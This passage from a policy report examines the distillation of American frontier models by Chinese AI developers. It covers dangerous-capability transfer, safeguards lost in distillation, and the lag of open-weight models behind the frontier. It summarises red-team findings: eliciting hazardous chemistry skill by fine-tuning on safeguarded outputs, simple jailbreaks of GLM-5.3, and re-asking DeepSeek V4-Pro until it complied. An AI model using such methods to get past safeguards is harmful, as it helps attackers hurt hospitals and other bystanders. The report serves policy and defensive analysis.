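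Results on other narrow tasks vary too. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), a student with 8 billion parameters learned to predict which parts of a document readers would pay attention to. It trained on the combined scores of five frontier models and was about as accurate as the best of them. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a much smaller student scored 82.8% for covering an article's topics, up from 78.5% before distillation. Its teacher scored 96.8%, so distillation closed less than a quarter of the gap.

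None of these student models was close to the frontier, and nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on a model like K3. Distillation probably gives Chinese developers a real advantage, especially in fields where they are weak, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the core of their work.

### Whether the gains include dangerous skills

A model that refuses dangerous requests can still pass on dangerous skills to models trained on its answers. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, asked well-guarded frontier models harmless questions in fields close to hazardous chemical production, then trained open-weight models on the answers. This recovered about 40% of the capability gap between the original open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. If those two scored 20 and 70 on a test,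 the newly trained model would score about 40. Using better frontier models and more training data increased the effect.

The most suggestive case involving hacking is that of Zhipu, which Anthropic accused of harvesting another American model's answers to cybersecurity problems. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 Zhipu had also distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever measured. In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is very good at hacking. This sequence fits the argument that distillation spreads dangerous capabilities, but Zhipu's own training could also explain GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

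The accused companies' models have improved quickly in US government tests. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's V3.1 trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the leading American ones. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) rated Zhipu's GLM-5.2 equal to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only four months before GLM-5.2 came out.

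Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network. Whatever Moonshot took from American models, K3 did not have the hacking ability of the best ones.

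GLM-5.3 is more worrying. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that the model can build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic has an interest in this finding, but the research group Epoch AI found much the same. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users of its Firefox browser. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

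Researchers disagree about how much harm such a model will do. In early autumn Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model, with more attacks but no sudden collapse. A few weeks later, developers disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but is nervous about it, and notes that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack.

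There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on both biological and hacking tasks. Neither SaferAI nor the government institutes tried to measure how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

### Whether safeguards carry over

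The White House's April memorandum, quoted by ASIS International, warned that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols" from their models, but distilled models often lack these protections to begin with. Distillation doesn't copy the teacher model's filters, and a distiller that collects useful answers gives the student model few examples of refusals to learn from.

Distillation can also weaken safeguards that the student already had. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained a Llama model on a medical model's answers and tested it with 50 harmful medical prompts. The student gave unsafe responses to 43 of them, the teacher to 33 and the original Llama model to 23. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar loss across several families of models, even though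 the students had trained only on harmless tasks.

Copying a teacher's refusals doesn't reliably make students safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that doing so left them easier to jailbreak. A more deliberate method worked in *SafeSteer* (2026), where researchers altered a teacher so that it refused nearly everything, then distilled its caution about harmful requests into four students without making them refuse harmless ones. The effects of distillation on other behavior are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models leaked private information less often than ordinary ones, but produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts.

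These experiments used small models, and several relied on automated judges. They still suggest that the developer's consent makes no difference to whether safeguards are lost. A start-up that distilled Claude with Anthropic's written permission could lose them just as a company that used false accounts could.

The accused companies' released models have weak safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, although it resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply just by asking again. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques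 that failed against Claude. But these results can't be blamed on distillation alone, because a developer that spends little on safeguards will release a poorly guarded model wherever its training data came from.

### Open release and military use

Several of the accused companies publish their models' parameters. AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its users, ban the dangerous ones or withdraw the model.

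Armed forces already use some of these models. A study of over 9,000 Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, cited by IAPS, found that the military wanted to use AI, including DeepSeek's models, in its operations. Another study, cited in Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, found that Russian developers had adapted Qwen and DeepSeek models for the war in Ukraine. SCSP found documented state use or research involving DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

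Some institutions linked to the Chinese military have distilled American models themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patent applications that found several such institutions doing so. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reaches similar conclusions from dozens of papers. A norm among AI companies would have little influence on a defence laboratory, which doesn't need those companies' respect or business.

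### How far behind are open-weight models?

If distillation speeds up proliferation, it should shorten the time between a frontier model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Several groups have measured this lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

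| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. Raschka notes that developers of closed models may also have reached the same scores months earlier with models they had not released.

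More importantly, the lag reflects not only distillation but also everything else that affects an open-weight developer's progress, including its own research, its chips and what it learns from published papers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, but we can't tell from that whether it would have been four months or fourteen months behind without distillation. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date, but Amazon and Moonshot differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to distillation. Measuring the effect of distillation would require comparing similar models trained with and without a teacher's outputs.

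### What a norm could delay

The public gains a dangerous capability as soon as one developer publishes a model that has it, so a norm that only some developers obey may delay nothing. Suppose three companies could each publish a model with a particular hacking skill in six months if they distill a frontier model, or in nine months if they don't. If two of them obey the norm and the third doesn't, anyone can still download a model with that skill in six months.

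The companies that obey the norm will probably be the careful ones, which would have tested their models and added safeguards anyway. Holding them back could make things worse, because businesses that want an open-weight model would have to choose one from a less careful developer. Interconnects predicts that Chinese companies will keep abusing American APIs even if the United States bans it.

The access version's rule against false accounts also would not stop someone from opening an honest account and asking the kind of harmless chemistry questions that Kaunismaa and colleagues used.

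If the norm held among all the leading open-weight developers, even a short delay could be useful. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, before similar models were widely available. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. With another two or three months, defenders could find and repair more.

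The investor and writer Kevin Xu doubts that the delay would last. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would cause a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies that lack the data of larger firms such as Xiaomi and ByteDance. Xu has also suggested that American companies may benefit from letting Chinese rivals distil, because companies that rely on it won't learn the techniques they need to take the lead. That approach may help American companies stay ahead over ten years, but it would not protect hospitals from attacks in the next year.

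### Concentration and open research

A strict norm could leave the most capable AI in fewer hands. Distillation is cheap compared with building a large computing cluster, and a small developer can buy a teacher model's answers as needed. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". Without it, a developer would need more chips, human experts or user data, which favours companies that already have them. Sokhansanj fears this concentration, which carries its own dangers if a few companies end up deciding who may use powerful AI and for what.

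Open-weight models have uses that a company selling access might never serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Neither is dangerous, and a rule limited to models with advanced hacking or biological skills wouldn't affect either. The permission version would apply equally to harmless and dangerous models.

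Safety researchers also depend on open models and distillation. Some of AISI's work requires access to a model's parameters. Much of the evidence that distillation is dangerous comes from experiments like those of Kaunismaa and colleagues, who trained open-weight models on commercial models' outputs. These researchers weren't building competing products, so a carefully written norm would exempt them. But a university might still avoid such work if it feared losing its API account over a misunderstanding.

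### Does safety give bystanders a reason to punish?

Public safety gives many more people a stake in the norm than developers' profits do. A hospital gains nothing when OpenAI recovers the cost of training a model, but someone could use GLM-5.3 to steal its patients' records. Banks, cloud providers and software companies face similar risks, in China as well as the United States.

Having a stake may still not be enough. A business that uses a poorly guarded open-weight model keeps all the savings, while the added risk falls on everyone. The savings can be large. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even if the business gave up the cheaper model, attackers could still download it. Bystanders with more influence, such as governments and the sites that host models, are more likely to make a difference.

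Taken alone, the safety argument also supports a different rule, one that covers every model with sufficiently dangerous skills, distilled or not. If GLM-5.3 helps attackers, it does so whether Zhipu distilled GPT-5.5 or wrote every training example itself. The safeguard version of the norm fits this concern best, because its requirements depend on what a developer releases. But it covers only distilled models, so a company that developed the same skills independently could release its model without safeguards and still comply.

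That broader rule would be easier to enforce in one respect, because independent testers can download a published model and check whether it will help with an attack, as CAISI and AISI do. An accuser needs account records or a fingerprint to prove distillation.

To slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, the norm would have to require more than good refusals, since users can remove them from an open-weight model. Developers would need to let outsiders test a model before publishing its parameters, and withhold the parameters if the model proved too dangerous. Kimi K3's release schedule left some time for this. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters by the 27th, and UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on the 23rd. Four days would have been very little time to act on a warning, but the testers could have given one without first establishing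 whether K3 had learned anything from Claude.
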